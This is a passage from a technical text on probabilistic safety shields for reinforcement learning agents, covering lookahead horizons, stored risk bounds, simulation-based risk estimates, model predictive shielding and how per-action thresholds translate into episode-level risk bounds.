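A robot that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds has time for any of the methods tested on TaxiNet, but not for sampling on Refuel. None of these experiments repeats the Snake measurements, so they do not show how far a current computer could look ahead in a game with that many states.

### When the danger lies just beyond the horizon

A shield with a short horizon can do more harm than no shield. The delivery robot's "short" route can end in a crash only on the fourth step, so with k = 3 its computed risk at A is 0, and any relative threshold above zero blocks "long". If the robot would otherwise have always taken the long route, the shield raises its crash rate from 2% to 30%. With k = 4, the shield blocks "short" instead.

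The online shield with k = 3 recalculates at B1, where the crash is within three steps. It finds the correct risk of 0.3, but the robot has no other action. Frequent recalculation does not help if the crash comes within the horizon only after the robot's last useful choice.

### Values at the edge of the horizon

The mistake at k = 3 comes from the starting values of the calculation. V_0 is zero in every state that is not bad, so the shield treats B3 as if the run ended safely there. A designer can give such states another value instead. Let w(s) be the assumed risk in a state where the lookahead stops but the run could continue. The calculation then starts from

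V_0(s) = 1 if s is bad, 0 if the run has ended safely in s, and w(s) otherwise

and continues with the usual recursion. For the robot at A with k = 3, only the value at B3 matters.

| Value at B3 | Risk of "long" | Risk of "short" | Allowed with δ = 0.5 | Allowed with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimistic) | 0.02 | 0 | "short" | both |
| 1 (pessimistic) | 0.02 | 1 | "long" | "long" |
| 0.35 (stored upper bound) | 0.02 | 0.35 | "long" | "long" |

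The optimistic value gives the ordinary Q_k, which is never higher than the unlimited-horizon risk Q. The pessimistic value treats every unfinished run as a crash, so its result is never lower than Q. The pessimistic value works well here because the long route ends after one step. If the long route took ten steps, a three-step lookahead would give both routes the same risk, 1.

Könighofer and colleagues describe an earlier method for continuous systems, model predictive shielding, that uses a less drastic version of the pessimistic value. Before each action, the method checks whether a known safe policy could, after that action, bring the system within k steps into a region where it can stay safe forever. If not, the safe policy takes over. States in this region have the edge value 0, and all others have the edge value 1. The designer needs to store only one bit per state, or a formula that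 describes the region. For a car, the region might be all states in which it has stopped at the side of the road.

A probabilistic shield can instead use a precomputed upper bound U(s) on the minimal risk V(s). The 0.35 in the table is such a bound, since the true risk at B3 is 0.3. V_k^U and Q_k^U denote the values that the shield calculates with U at the edge. Q_k^U is an upper bound on Q for every action and every k.

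The proof again climbs one step at a time. At k = 0 the claim holds because U(s) ≥ V(s). Now suppose that V_{k−1}^U(s′) ≥ V(s′) in every state s′. Averaging both sides over the next states gives

Q_k^U(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s′) · V_{k−1}^U(s′) ≥ Σ P(s,a,s′) · V(s′) = Q(s,a)

If this holds for every action in s, it also holds for the smallest value, so V_k^U(s) ≥ V(s), and the argument can continue with the next step.

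If Q_k^U(s,a) is at most λ, then so is the true risk Q(s,a), as long as the model's probabilities are correct. This holds even for k = 1. Safety no longer requires a long lookahead, but a longer one tightens the bound, so the shield blocks fewer harmless actions.

The relative rule needs more care because it compares two risks. Suppose the safest action has a true risk of 0.02 and an upper bound of 0.04, and another action has a true risk of 0.06 and an upper bound of 0.07. With δ = 0.5, a shield that uses the upper bounds allows the second action, because half of 0.07 is less than 0.04, even though its true risk is three times that of the safest action. To avoid this, the shield can compare each action's upper bound with a lower bound on V(s), computed from the same local model with stored lower bounds at the edge. It should also always allow the action with the smallest upper bound, so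 that the agent has at least one action available.

Limiting each action's risk also does not guarantee that the next state will have an action within the limit. Brorholt and colleagues point this out about their 2026 shield, which has an absolute threshold. For example, suppose an action leads to a harmless state with probability 0.9 and to a state with a risk of 0.4 with probability 0.1. Its risk is 0.04, so the shield allows it at λ = 0.05, but one time in ten the robot reaches the riskier state and needs the fallback action.

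### What the stored table has to contain

The upper bounds can come from a much coarser model than the one the lookahead uses. If a warehouse has 10,000 locations, and ten yes-or-no details affect the risk at each one, a full table of minimal risks has 10.24 million entries and takes 41 MB at 4 bytes each. A table with one bound per location takes 40 kB. The lookahead's local model still includes the ten details for the area around the robot.

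Each coarse entry must be an upper bound on the risk in every detailed state it stands for, so an average is not enough. For a location that could be wet or dry, the designer has to calculate the entry as if the floor were wet.

Suppose a robot must make ten moves to reach an exit and slips with probability 0.01 per move on dry floor and 0.10 on wet floor. The coarse table assumes wet floor everywhere and gives a risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The robot can see that the next six moves are on dry floor. A six-step lookahead that uses the table for the remaining four moves gives

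1 − 0.99⁶ · 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.38

This is the true risk if those last four moves are on wet floor. If they are on dry floor, the true risk is about 0.10, and the bound is still too high. With a value of 0 at the edge, the calculation would give 0.06, which is too low in either case.

How much the coarseness of the table matters depends on how often the run is still going when the lookahead stops. Let η be the largest amount by which U exceeds V, and let p_k be the probability that the run has not ended after k steps if the agent always follows the safest policy. Then

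V_k^U(s) − V(s) ≤ η · p_k

To see why, suppose the agent follows the safest policy throughout. U is not used in runs that end within k steps, and it adds at most η in the others. The shield calculates the minimum over all policies, so its result cannot be higher than the value for this policy. If a tenth of the remaining runs end at each step, p₂₀ is about 0.12, and a table that is wrong by up to 0.2 changes the result of a 20-step lookahead by at most 0.024.

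If runs never end, p_k stays close to 1 and this formula gives no improvement. V itself is then often 1, as it was for the patrol robot, so a bound on it is useless. The designer can instead store an upper bound on the risk over a fixed number of further steps. If the stored bound is on V_50, the risk over 50 steps, a ten-step lookahead that uses it at the edge gives an upper bound on the risk over 60 steps. The patrol robot has a crash probability of 0.001 per step when it is careful, so the stored value would be about 0.049 and the result about 0.058.

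The method of calculation matters too. Ordinary value iteration is unsuitable because its values are too low if it stops early. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also requires the upper bound to be inductive, which means that in every state that is not bad

min over a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · U(s′) ≤ U(s)

Without this property, the entries in the table can be inconsistent. For example, a state might have a bound of 0.04 while its neighbours' bounds are so loose that every action has a calculated risk of 0.2. With λ = 0.05 and a one-step lookahead, the shield would then block every action, even though the table shows that the agent can keep its risk to 0.04. With an inductive bound, at least one action always has a calculated risk of at most U(s), and each extra step of lookahead either lowers the bound V_k^U or leaves it unchanged.

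Interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration can all produce such bounds, and none is clearly the fastest. The descending half of interval iteration is especially convenient for a coarse table. Its values start at 1 and never increase, so they are inductive upper bounds even if the designer stops it early. In a coarse model, each round must use the worst detailed state in every cell so that the resulting table is also inductive for the detailed model.

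If the table is exact, a one-step lookahead already gives the exact Q. Heck and colleagues use this combination in their version of the relative rule. Their program stores the minimal risk of each state and averages it over the next states at every decision. On models with 15 to 87,000 states, it handled 2,200 to 3,000 decisions a second, including the simulation. (They also describe an "online" shield, but that one learns between episodes which actions it can allow, and does not look ahead.)

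Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, apply a similar method to fairness. Their shields occasionally reverse a decision, such as which of two companies' advertisements to display, to keep the running average within a fair range. Before deployment, the researchers calculate the exact probability of leaving this range up to a horizon and bound the probability of leaving it later. This bound shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, and the work grows only quadratically because there are just t + 1 possible totals after t decisions. Physical systems rarely have both advantages. In Snake the work grew exponentially, and the patrol robot is in as much danger after the horizon as before it.

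### Choosing the horizon

The time available sets an upper limit on k, and the distance between a mistake and its consequences sets a lower one.

1. Find the shortest time between the start of a calculation and the moment when the agent needs the answer. For a robot in a corridor, this is the time it takes to drive through the shortest corridor. If the shield has to recalculate after another agent's choice, count from the last such choice.
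2. On the computer that will run the shield, time many calculations for each k, including crowded situations. Choose the largest k for which even the slowest calculation fits, with some time to spare.
3. For each decision, find the largest number of steps that could pass between the last choice that still makes a difference and the harm itself. The largest such number in the model is the smallest safe k for a shield with zeros at the edge.
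4. If the horizon from step 3 fits within the limit from step 2, use it with a small margin. If it does not, store upper bounds for the edge, start the calculation earlier or give the system more time by slowing it down.

For the delivery robot, step 3 gives k = 4. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop. If it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, the horizon must be at least 20 steps, plus any delay before the brakes respond. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision states. That horizon covers harm in the next corridor, but not a trap that closes two corridors later.

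A designer can choose k by calculating the exact unlimited-horizon risks for a small version of the system and finding the smallest k at which the lookahead makes the same decisions. The small version has to contain the longest corridor or the slowest manoeuvre of the real one. This test is better than lengthening the horizon until the shield's decisions stop changing. On the delivery robot, the relative rule gives the same wrong answer for k = 1, 2 and 3, so a designer who stopped there would miss the correct one.

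In step 2, the designer should use the longest computation time, not the average. At horizon 20 in the Snake experiments, the average was under one second, but the worst case was about three. If a snake can cross a corridor in one second, the longest horizon that can always be computed in time is 17. If a trap can take 25 steps to close, the growth factor of 1.44 per step suggests a worst case of almost 20 seconds, so a shield that assigns zero risk at the edge of the horizon cannot protect the snake from that trap.

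Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computation time, so they restrict the method to systems that can do something harmless, such as wait, when the result is late. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a robot in a corridor can usually stop, although a forklift may still drive into it.

Stored upper bounds make late answers less of a problem. The shield can begin with a one-step lookahead, which is almost instant, and repeat the calculation with a longer horizon until time runs out. Whenever it stops, the last completed calculation gives a valid upper bound on the risk of each action. If the shield adds three steps at a time and the work triples with each addition, all the earlier calculations together take only about half as much work as the last one.

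## Looking ahead by simulation when the model cannot be enumerated

The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues needs a list of every possible next state and its probability. Many systems have no such list. For example, a physics engine or a game emulator takes a state and an action and returns a single next state, and nobody can list every state it might return. A shield can still look ahead by running the simulator forward from the current state. It can try every sequence of actions, sample some possible futures, or check that one known emergency manoeuvre still works.

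### Trying every sequence of actions in an emulator

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) presents a shield for Atari 2600 games. The state of such a game is only 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, but the rules that turn one state into the next are implicit in the game's code. The shield does not need an explicit statement of those rules because it can run the emulator to predict later states. The emulator also runs the real game, so its predictions contain no model error.

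Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Their program detects violations by reading the score and the number of lives or by checking for coloured pixels in particular places on the screen. In Assault, for example, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often. The games are deterministic once they start, so the researchers varied the starting state by letting a game run for a different number of steps before the agent took over. This gave 30 starting states, so 30 runs covered every case.

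When seven trained agents were tested without a shield, the agent satisfied the property from every start in only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. All seven violated 24 of the properties, including the one about overheating.

Their bounded-prescience shield then checked two of the agents, DQN and IQN, before every action:

1. Simulate the agent's own choices for the next few steps. If they lead to no bad state, let the agent act.
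2. Otherwise, go back and try other sequences of actions.
3. Among the actions that begin a safe sequence, take the one the agent ranks highest.
4. If no sequence is safe, let the agent do what it wanted to do.

A game has up to 18 actions, so there are up to 5,832 possible sequences over three steps, about 1.9 million over five and about 3.6 trillion over ten. The shield rarely has to try them all, because the agent's own plan is usually safe for the next few steps. In the worst case, though, the number of sequences it must try grows exponentially with the horizon.

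With a horizon of five steps, both agents satisfied all the properties that Giacobbe and Kroening call shallow, from every start. A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most ten frames earlier. Examples are not letting the gun overheat and staying inside the court in the basketball game Double Dunk. Three steps were enough for the simplest properties. The shield also removed violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied from most starts. But DQN still violated 26 of the 43 properties from every start, and IQN violated 21.

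One property in the game Bowling requires every ball to hit at least one pin. When a ball misses, the throw that caused the miss happened hundreds of frames earlier, so a five-step shield detects the problem long after the player's last chance to prevent it. Even a 100-step horizon would allow 18¹⁰⁰ action sequences, a number with 126 digits.

A single safe sequence is enough only because the game executes it exactly. Some versions of these games repeat the player's previous action with probability 0.25 at each frame. An escape that needs five changes of action in five frames would go as planned with probability 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. To measure the risk in such a game, the shield has to simulate the same plan many times.

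### How many simulated runs a risk estimate needs

The simplest estimate of a risk is the fraction of simulated runs that reach a bad state. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a risk to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. A shield with an absolute threshold can manage with far fewer, because it only has to show that the risk is below a limit. If the true risk is ε or more, the probability that n independent runs all avoid the bad states is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

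n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

which is close to 3/ε when ε is small.

| What the runs should establish, with 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The risk to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| The risk to within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| A risk below 0.01, if no run has a violation | 299 |
| A risk below 0.001, if no run has a violation | 2,995 |
| A risk below 0.0001, if no run has a violation | 29,956 |

For a robot that decides every 0.1 seconds and needs 20 steps to stop, the last row requires simulating about six million steps per second for each action checked. The runs are independent, so the shield can spread them over many processors.

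A test that allows no violations rejects many actions that are well within the risk limit. An action with a risk of 0.001, a tenth of the limit, passes all 299 runs with probability 0.74, so the shield blocks it about a quarter of the time. An action with a risk of 0.0001 passes with probability 0.97. A designer can make the test less strict by using more runs and allowing a few violations.

Every check can also produce a wrong estimate. An action with a risk of 0.02 passes the 299-run test with probability 0.0024. But if the robot stays in place and proposes the same action every 0.1 seconds, with fresh simulations each time, the action has an even chance of passing within about 29 seconds. The shield can prevent this by recording that it rejected the action in this state, or by reusing the same random numbers until the situation changes.

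Each simulation also has to follow some policy after the action being checked, so it estimates that policy's risk. Suppose a robot drives towards a crossing, where it will crash with probability 0.2 if it keeps its speed and 0.01 if it brakes. A shield that simulates the agent's own policy, which keeps its speed, will find a risk of about 0.2, although the minimal risk is at most 0.01. No policy's true risk is below the minimal risk, so apart from sampling error the shield may overestimate the minimal risk but won't underestimate it, and how much it blocks depends on which policy it simulates.

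### Sampling futures from a learned world model

Most real environments have no exact emulator. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a world model, a neural network that learns from the agent's experience to predict what will happen next. Its world model, DreamerV3, compresses what the agent has seen into a list of numbers called a latent state and can predict the next latent state without drawing the next image. The designer only has to supply a label that marks each observed state as bad or not.

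The agent has a task policy, whose objective is to earn reward, and a safe policy, whose only objective is to avoid bad states. Two more networks, the safety critics, estimate the future cost of continuing with the task policy. Cost comes only from reaching bad states.

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates 512 futures that begin with this action and continue with the task policy for 15 steps.
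3. The safety critics estimate the cost of what follows, which is meant to extend the horizon to 30 steps.
4. If at least 99% of the futures count as safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the safe policy chooses.

An earlier method, latent shielding, also simulated the agent in a world model but stopped after 15 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli added the critics because a learned model's errors accumulate in longer simulations.

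#### The stated guarantee

The permitted risk over 30 steps is 0.1. The shield keeps a margin of 0.09 for errors in the estimate, so it allows an action only if at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe (at most five violations in 512). If the estimate is within 0.09 of the true risk, the true risk of an allowed action is at most 0.1.

If the simulator used the true transition probabilities, an estimate from 512 sampled futures would be off by more than 0.09 with probability at most 0.0005. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of that margin for model error, which leaves 0.045 for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a larger sampling error at 0.25, so the theorem gives 75% confidence for each check with these settings. With 911 futures, it would give 95%.

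Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here. An exact calculation shows that if five of 512 futures contain a violation, the risk in the world model is below about 0.02 with 95% confidence. The accuracy of the world model is a much bigger concern. The theorem assumes that in every state the model's distribution over next states is within a total variation distance of 0.09/30 = 0.003 of the true one.

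Even that is not accurate enough. The proof bounds the resulting error in the 30-step risk by 0.045, but the error can be almost twice as large. For example, if the real system has a 0.003 chance of a violation at every step and the world model omits it, the 30-step risks differ by 0.086. The theorem holds only if the distance is at most 0.0015.

Nobody measured this distance for the world model. Goodall and Belardinelli write that training aims to make it small, in the hope that their results apply. They also give a formula for how many observations a model needs if it estimates probabilities by counting. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, the formula gives about 11 million observations of each action in each state to reach a distance of 0.003 with 95% confidence. Their Atari agents trained for only 10 million steps in total.

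#### How a critic can hide a risk

The critics serve the same purpose as the stored values at the edge of a horizon, but they are estimates, not upper bounds. Suppose a violation has a cost of 1 and the shield discounts costs by a factor of 0.99 per step. A violation at step 30 then has a discounted cost of 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75, and an earlier violation has a higher one. The shield therefore treats a future as safe if its total discounted cost is below 0.75.

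This works for violations that the simulation reaches, but a critic returns an average over everything that might happen next. If a simulated future ends in a state where the agent has a 50% chance of an immediate violation, even a perfectly accurate critic returns a cost of about 0.5, and the shield counts that future as safe. The shield could avoid this by adding up the estimated violation probabilities across the 512 futures instead of classifying each one as safe or unsafe.

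Goodall and Belardinelli also train two critics and use the lower estimate, to keep the shield from being too conservative. Using the lower estimate is cautious when critics predict reward, but it makes the shield less cautious when they predict harm.

#### Results on five games

They compared the shielded agent with the same agent without a shield and with a version penalized for violations during training. Each agent trained once on each game, for 10 million steps.

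| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

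The shield reduced violations in every game, from 21% in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. The best score rose in three games and stayed about the same in the other two, probably because avoiding harm also helps a player score in these games. Each agent was trained only once per game, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In Enduro, two unshielded agents without a world model, Rainbow and IQN, had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

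The shielded Enduro agent averaged 0.4 violations per 30 steps, although the shield is meant to limit the probability of any violation in 30 steps to 0.1. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one crash may count at several steps and the average includes early training, when the world model, the critics and the safe policy had learned very little. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees in that period.

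The shield simulates the task policy, but when the simulations show too much danger, it hands control to the safe policy, which it has not simulated. Suppose a car approaches a wall and the task policy usually turns away in time. The simulated danger stays acceptable until the car is close and the turn no longer looks certain. By then the car may be too close for the safe policy to stop it.

#### Later versions

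*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the guarantees to continuous states and actions, where counting observations is impossible because the agent almost never visits the same state twice. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a predictive shield to Dyna-Q, an algorithm that trains an agent on both real steps and steps simulated by a learned model.

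Two methods from 2026 focus on recovery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a margin of uncertainty with each prediction. RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, covers regular safety properties, requirements that a finite automaton can check during the run. Shields that simulate the backup policy have the advantage of checking the policy that would actually take over.

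### Keeping a backup policy available

Model predictive shielding checks only whether a backup policy could still keep the system safe after the agent's next action. Bastani (2019) developed it for deterministic systems with known dynamics in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The designer needs a set of states in which the backup policy can stay safe forever, such as states where a car has stopped. A state is recoverable if the backup policy reaches this set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state.

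To check an action, the shield simulates one step of the agent's policy and then up to N steps of the backup policy. If the state after the agent's step is not recoverable, the backup policy takes over.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 12.5 metres away, needs 10 metres to stop, and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it keeps its speed, the distance falls to 11.5 metres after one step and 10.5 after two. The car could still stop from either distance, so the shield allows both steps. A third step would leave 9.5 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the shield brakes at 10.5 metres and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

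#### Why the backup never runs out

If the system starts in a recoverable state, every later state is recoverable too. Assume that the current state is recoverable. There are two cases:

- The agent acts. The shield allows this only if the next state is recoverable.
- The backup policy acts. The shield knows that this policy has a safe route from the current state, and the next state lies on that route. If the system has already reached the set where the backup policy is safe forever, it stays there.

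In both cases the next state is recoverable, so the same argument applies at every later step. No recoverable state is bad, so the system never reaches a bad state. The shield does not need to search for a safe action because it has already simulated one.

Each check takes at most N + 1 simulated steps, regardless of how many variables describe the system. The car needs 20 steps to stop, so its shield simulates about 21 steps per decision. With three actions (accelerate, hold speed and brake), there are about 3.5 billion possible 20-step sequences to try. If a check takes too long, the shield can stop it and use the backup policy, which is safe from the current state.

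If N is too short, the shield blocks more actions than necessary but does not allow a dangerous one, because a simulation counts as a success only if it ends in a state that is safe forever.

#### Building and testing the backup policy

The backup policy has one part that brings the system to rest and another that keeps it there. The first part can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. A poor network makes the shield block more actions but cannot make it unsafe. The second part must be proven to keep the system at rest. This is simple for a stopped car, but an upright pole falls over at the slightest disturbance, so Bastani computes a region around the upright position within which a feedback controller can always keep the pole up.

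He tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to the right. The agent had trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 steps without the shield, the pole was outside its permitted angle almost all the time. With the shield, it stayed within the limit in all 100 test runs, though the cart moved more slowly. A shield without the part that brings the system to rest was also safe, but the cart barely moved because the system could never leave the region around the upright position.

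#### Steering around the obstacle

A backup policy that only stops can leave the agent stuck. If a robot's goal lies beyond an obstacle, the agent drives forward, the shield brakes, and the agent tries to drive forward again. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a planner to find a better recovery action. When the agent's action fails the check, the planner searches five steps ahead, through recoverable states only, for the action sequence with the most reward. It uses the agent's estimate of reward beyond those steps. If it finds no plan, the backup policy acts.

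The proof of safety still holds because the planner, like the agent, may only move to recoverable states. An error in the reward estimate can slow the robot but cannot cause a collision.

On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode with the planner and 90 times without it. These figures are averages of the individual results. The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match its table, although its reported 76% reduction does. In the hardest task, the robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. For one of the two robot types tested, the average return was 13.0 with the planner and −0.9 without it. Most robots without the planner never got past the first wall.

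Banerjee and colleagues' planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised, single-threaded Python, which is too slow for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. It examined about 1,000 states per search, although five steps with ten candidate actions each allow 100,000 sequences. The planner also requires a deterministic model and perfect information about the state.

### What changes when the dynamics are random

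With random disturbances, a single simulation of the backup policy no longer shows what will happen. The designer can require that the policy succeed with a probability of at least 0.99, but the proof then fails at the step where the backup policy acts because, as with an absolute threshold, a state that meets the requirement can lead to one that does not. If braking succeeds with probability 0.99 on average but only 0.9 on ice, a car that slides onto ice after it starts to brake no longer meets the requirement, and the shield has no better option than to keep braking.

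In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) prove a safety guarantee for the next step only. They acknowledge that it does not ensure safety over an unlimited run, and argue that their assumptions rule out a stronger guarantee because a disturbance at any step could be large enough to push the system into an unsafe state.

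Their shield simulates the backup policy many times and, for each future step, fits a box around all the simulated states. It allows the agent's action if every box avoids the bad states and the last box lies within the region where the system can stay safe. With four state variables, their formula requires about 587,000 simulations to ensure, with 95% confidence, that a box contains the true state with probability 0.99. The shield needs a box for every step of the recovery, so the failure probabilities add up.

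In their experiments, Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations. Under the formula, the failure probability for one box can then be as high as about 0.15. They also computed the boxes only once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere, which they say breaks the guarantee. The shield still prevented every violation in 50 scenarios with three random seeds each. If all 150 runs are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2% per run. A shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than no shield.

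Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, replaced the boxes with the simpler test of whether the risk is below a limit. Each simulation takes one step with the agent's policy and then follows the backup policy, and the shield allows the action only if every simulation succeeds. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01 takes 299 simulations. They report that their method can be over 100 times faster than the earlier one at the same confidence level. They also prove that the system can stay in its resting region if the disturbances are bounded and the dynamics are smooth enough.

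To cover a whole run, Bastani and colleagues divide both the permitted failure probability and the permitted chance of a wrong test among all the checks. The t-th check gets a share of 6/(π²t²) of each, and these shares add up to 1 however long the run lasts. For totals of 0.01 and 0.05, the number of simulations per check grows quickly:

| Check | Simulations needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 573 |
| 10th | about 133,000 |
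| 100th | about 21 million |

At ten decisions per second, the robot reaches the 100th check after ten seconds. If the designer knows that the run will have exactly 100 checks, equal shares require far fewer simulations, about 76,000 per check. Bastani and colleagues expect practical systems to use the same two probabilities at every check. The number of simulations per check then stays at 299, but the guarantee applies to each check separately.

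## Working out the probability bound the running system gets

A shield's threshold limits the risk of each action, while the episode bound ν limits the risk of a whole run. Because the agent may take many risky actions in a run, their combined risk can exceed ν even if the shield checks every action correctly.

### A chain that passes every check

Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row, s₀, s₁ and s₂. In s₀ and s₁, the agent can either move safely to the next state or take a risky action, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. In s₂, its only action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely.

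The danger in s₂ is unavoidable, so the minimal risk is 0.1 in all three states. The risky action has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 in both s₀ and s₁. With δ = 0.5, the relative rule allows it both times because half of 0.19 is 0.095, which is below the minimal risk of 0.1. An agent that takes both risky actions reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the required bound of ν = 0.2. An absolute threshold of λ = 0.2 also allows both actions, since 0.19 is below 0.2, and so leads to the same violation.

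Taking one risky action would be acceptable, because the run's risk would then be 0.19, but no value of δ or λ makes the shield allow exactly one. The shield blocks both risky actions if δ is above about 0.53 and allows both otherwise. A shield that allows only one has to record whether the agent has already taken the other.

Even a single action allowed by the relative rule can break the requirement. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.3, the rule with δ = 0.5 allows both, although only the safest meets ν = 0.2.

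### The accounting rule

The excess of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which it raises the risk above the minimum. The excesses of all the actions in a run determine how dangerous the run is:

Pr(harm by time T) ≤ V(s₀) + E[ Σ (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)) ], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

E is the average over everything that could happen in the run, including the agent's random choices. We derive the rule by treating a bad state as the end of the run, so V stays at 1 and no further excess arises.

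1. By the definition of Q, the average of V over the next states is Q(s_t,a_t). Each action therefore raises the minimal risk, on average, by exactly its excess.
2. Adding up the first T steps gives E[V(s_T)] = V(s₀) + E[ Σ (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)) ].
3. V(s_T) is 1 if the run has reached a bad state and at least 0 if it has not. The probability of harm by time T is therefore at most E[V(s_T)].

If every run has ended by time T, V(s_T) is always 0 or 1 and the two sides are equal. In the chain, the first risky action has an excess of 0.09. The second has the same excess, but the agent survives to take it only with probability 0.9. The total is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.271, as before.

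The rule gives the guarantee for each threshold when the shield uses unlimited-horizon values and falls back to the safest action. A fallback action has no excess. A free choice, in which the shield lets the agent take an action other than the safest one, has an excess of at most λ under the absolute rule. A run with at most n free choices therefore has a risk of at most V(s₀) + nλ.

Suppose ν = 0.05, V(s₀) = 0.02 and n = 10. Then λ = 0.003 is low enough to guarantee ν, but it is below the minimal risk at the start, V(s₀), so the absolute rule rejects every action there and forces the agent to take the safest one. An additive rule, which limits the excess to 0.003, gives the same guarantee and still leaves the agent some choice.

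Under the relative rule, Q is at most V/δ, so each free choice multiplies the average minimal risk by at most 1/δ. After n free choices, the risk is at most V(s₀)/δⁿ. In the chain, this bound is 0.1/0.5² = 0.4, well above the true risk of 0.271. With δ = 0.9 and ten free choices, the bound is 2.9 times the minimal risk at the start. If that minimal risk is zero, the bound is also zero, because the relative rule then blocks every action that carries any risk.

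Goodall and Belardinelli give each step t its own limit ε_t, with limits that sum to at most ε. For a run of T steps, each limit can be ε/T, and for an endless run, the limits can shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. Their shield measures risk under a backup policy, so the accounting rule must use that policy's risk in place of V. The run's risk is then at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus ε, so the designer should subtract that starting risk from ν and divide the rest among the steps.

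### Why the rule fails with a short horizon

With k-step values, the derivation breaks at its first step. The average that gives Q_k(s,a) uses the values V_{k−1} of the next states, because one of the k steps has passed. At the next decision, however, the shield looks k steps ahead again and starts from V_k, which can be higher. The difference is risk that has just come into view, and no check has counted it. The corrected rule has another term:

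Pr(harm by time T) ≤ V_k(s₀) + E[ Σ (Q_k(s_t,a_t) − V_k(s_t)) ] + E[ Σ (V_k(s_t) − V_{k−1}(s_t)) ]

The last sum runs over the states s₁ to s_T. For the delivery robot on its "short" route with k = 3, the minimal risk at A and the excess of "short" are both zero. At B1 the three-step risk is 0.3 and the two-step risk is 0, so the last sum contributes 0.3, which is the whole risk of the route. No threshold on Q_k can limit this sum.

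The shield of Brorholt and colleagues has a related gap, because it keeps the computation manageable by ignoring the risk that the agent has already taken.

If the designer knows that a run lasts N steps, the shield can avoid the problem by shortening the horizon as the run proceeds. After t steps it uses V_{N−t} and Q_{N−t}, which cover exactly the rest of the run, so the original derivation applies again. Value iteration already computes all these values, but the program now has to store the values from every round. For the Pac-Man table with one ghost, 100 rounds would take about 730 MB instead of 7.3 MB.

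Online lookahead rarely reaches the end of the run, but it can use stored upper bounds at the edge of its horizon. If these bounds are inductive, looking one step further never raises the computed risk. The last term is then zero or negative, and the accounting rule holds with the upper bounds in place of V_k and Q_k.

### From one run to many

An episode bound covers one episode. If the delivery robot always takes the long route, it crashes on 2% of its deliveries. The probability of at least one crash in 50 deliveries is

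1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The probability of at least one crash in 50 deliveries is the same whether one robot makes them all, with repairs after a crash, or 50 robots make one each. To keep that probability below 0.05, the operator needs a risk of about 0.001 per delivery. No shield can achieve this with the robot's two routes, because even the safer one has a risk of 0.02. A requirement such as "at most 5%" is therefore incomplete unless it states whether it applies to a delivery, a working day or the life of the robot.

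### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can offer both of the classical shield's guarantees, correctness and minimum interference, for every MDP when ν is strictly between 0 and 1.

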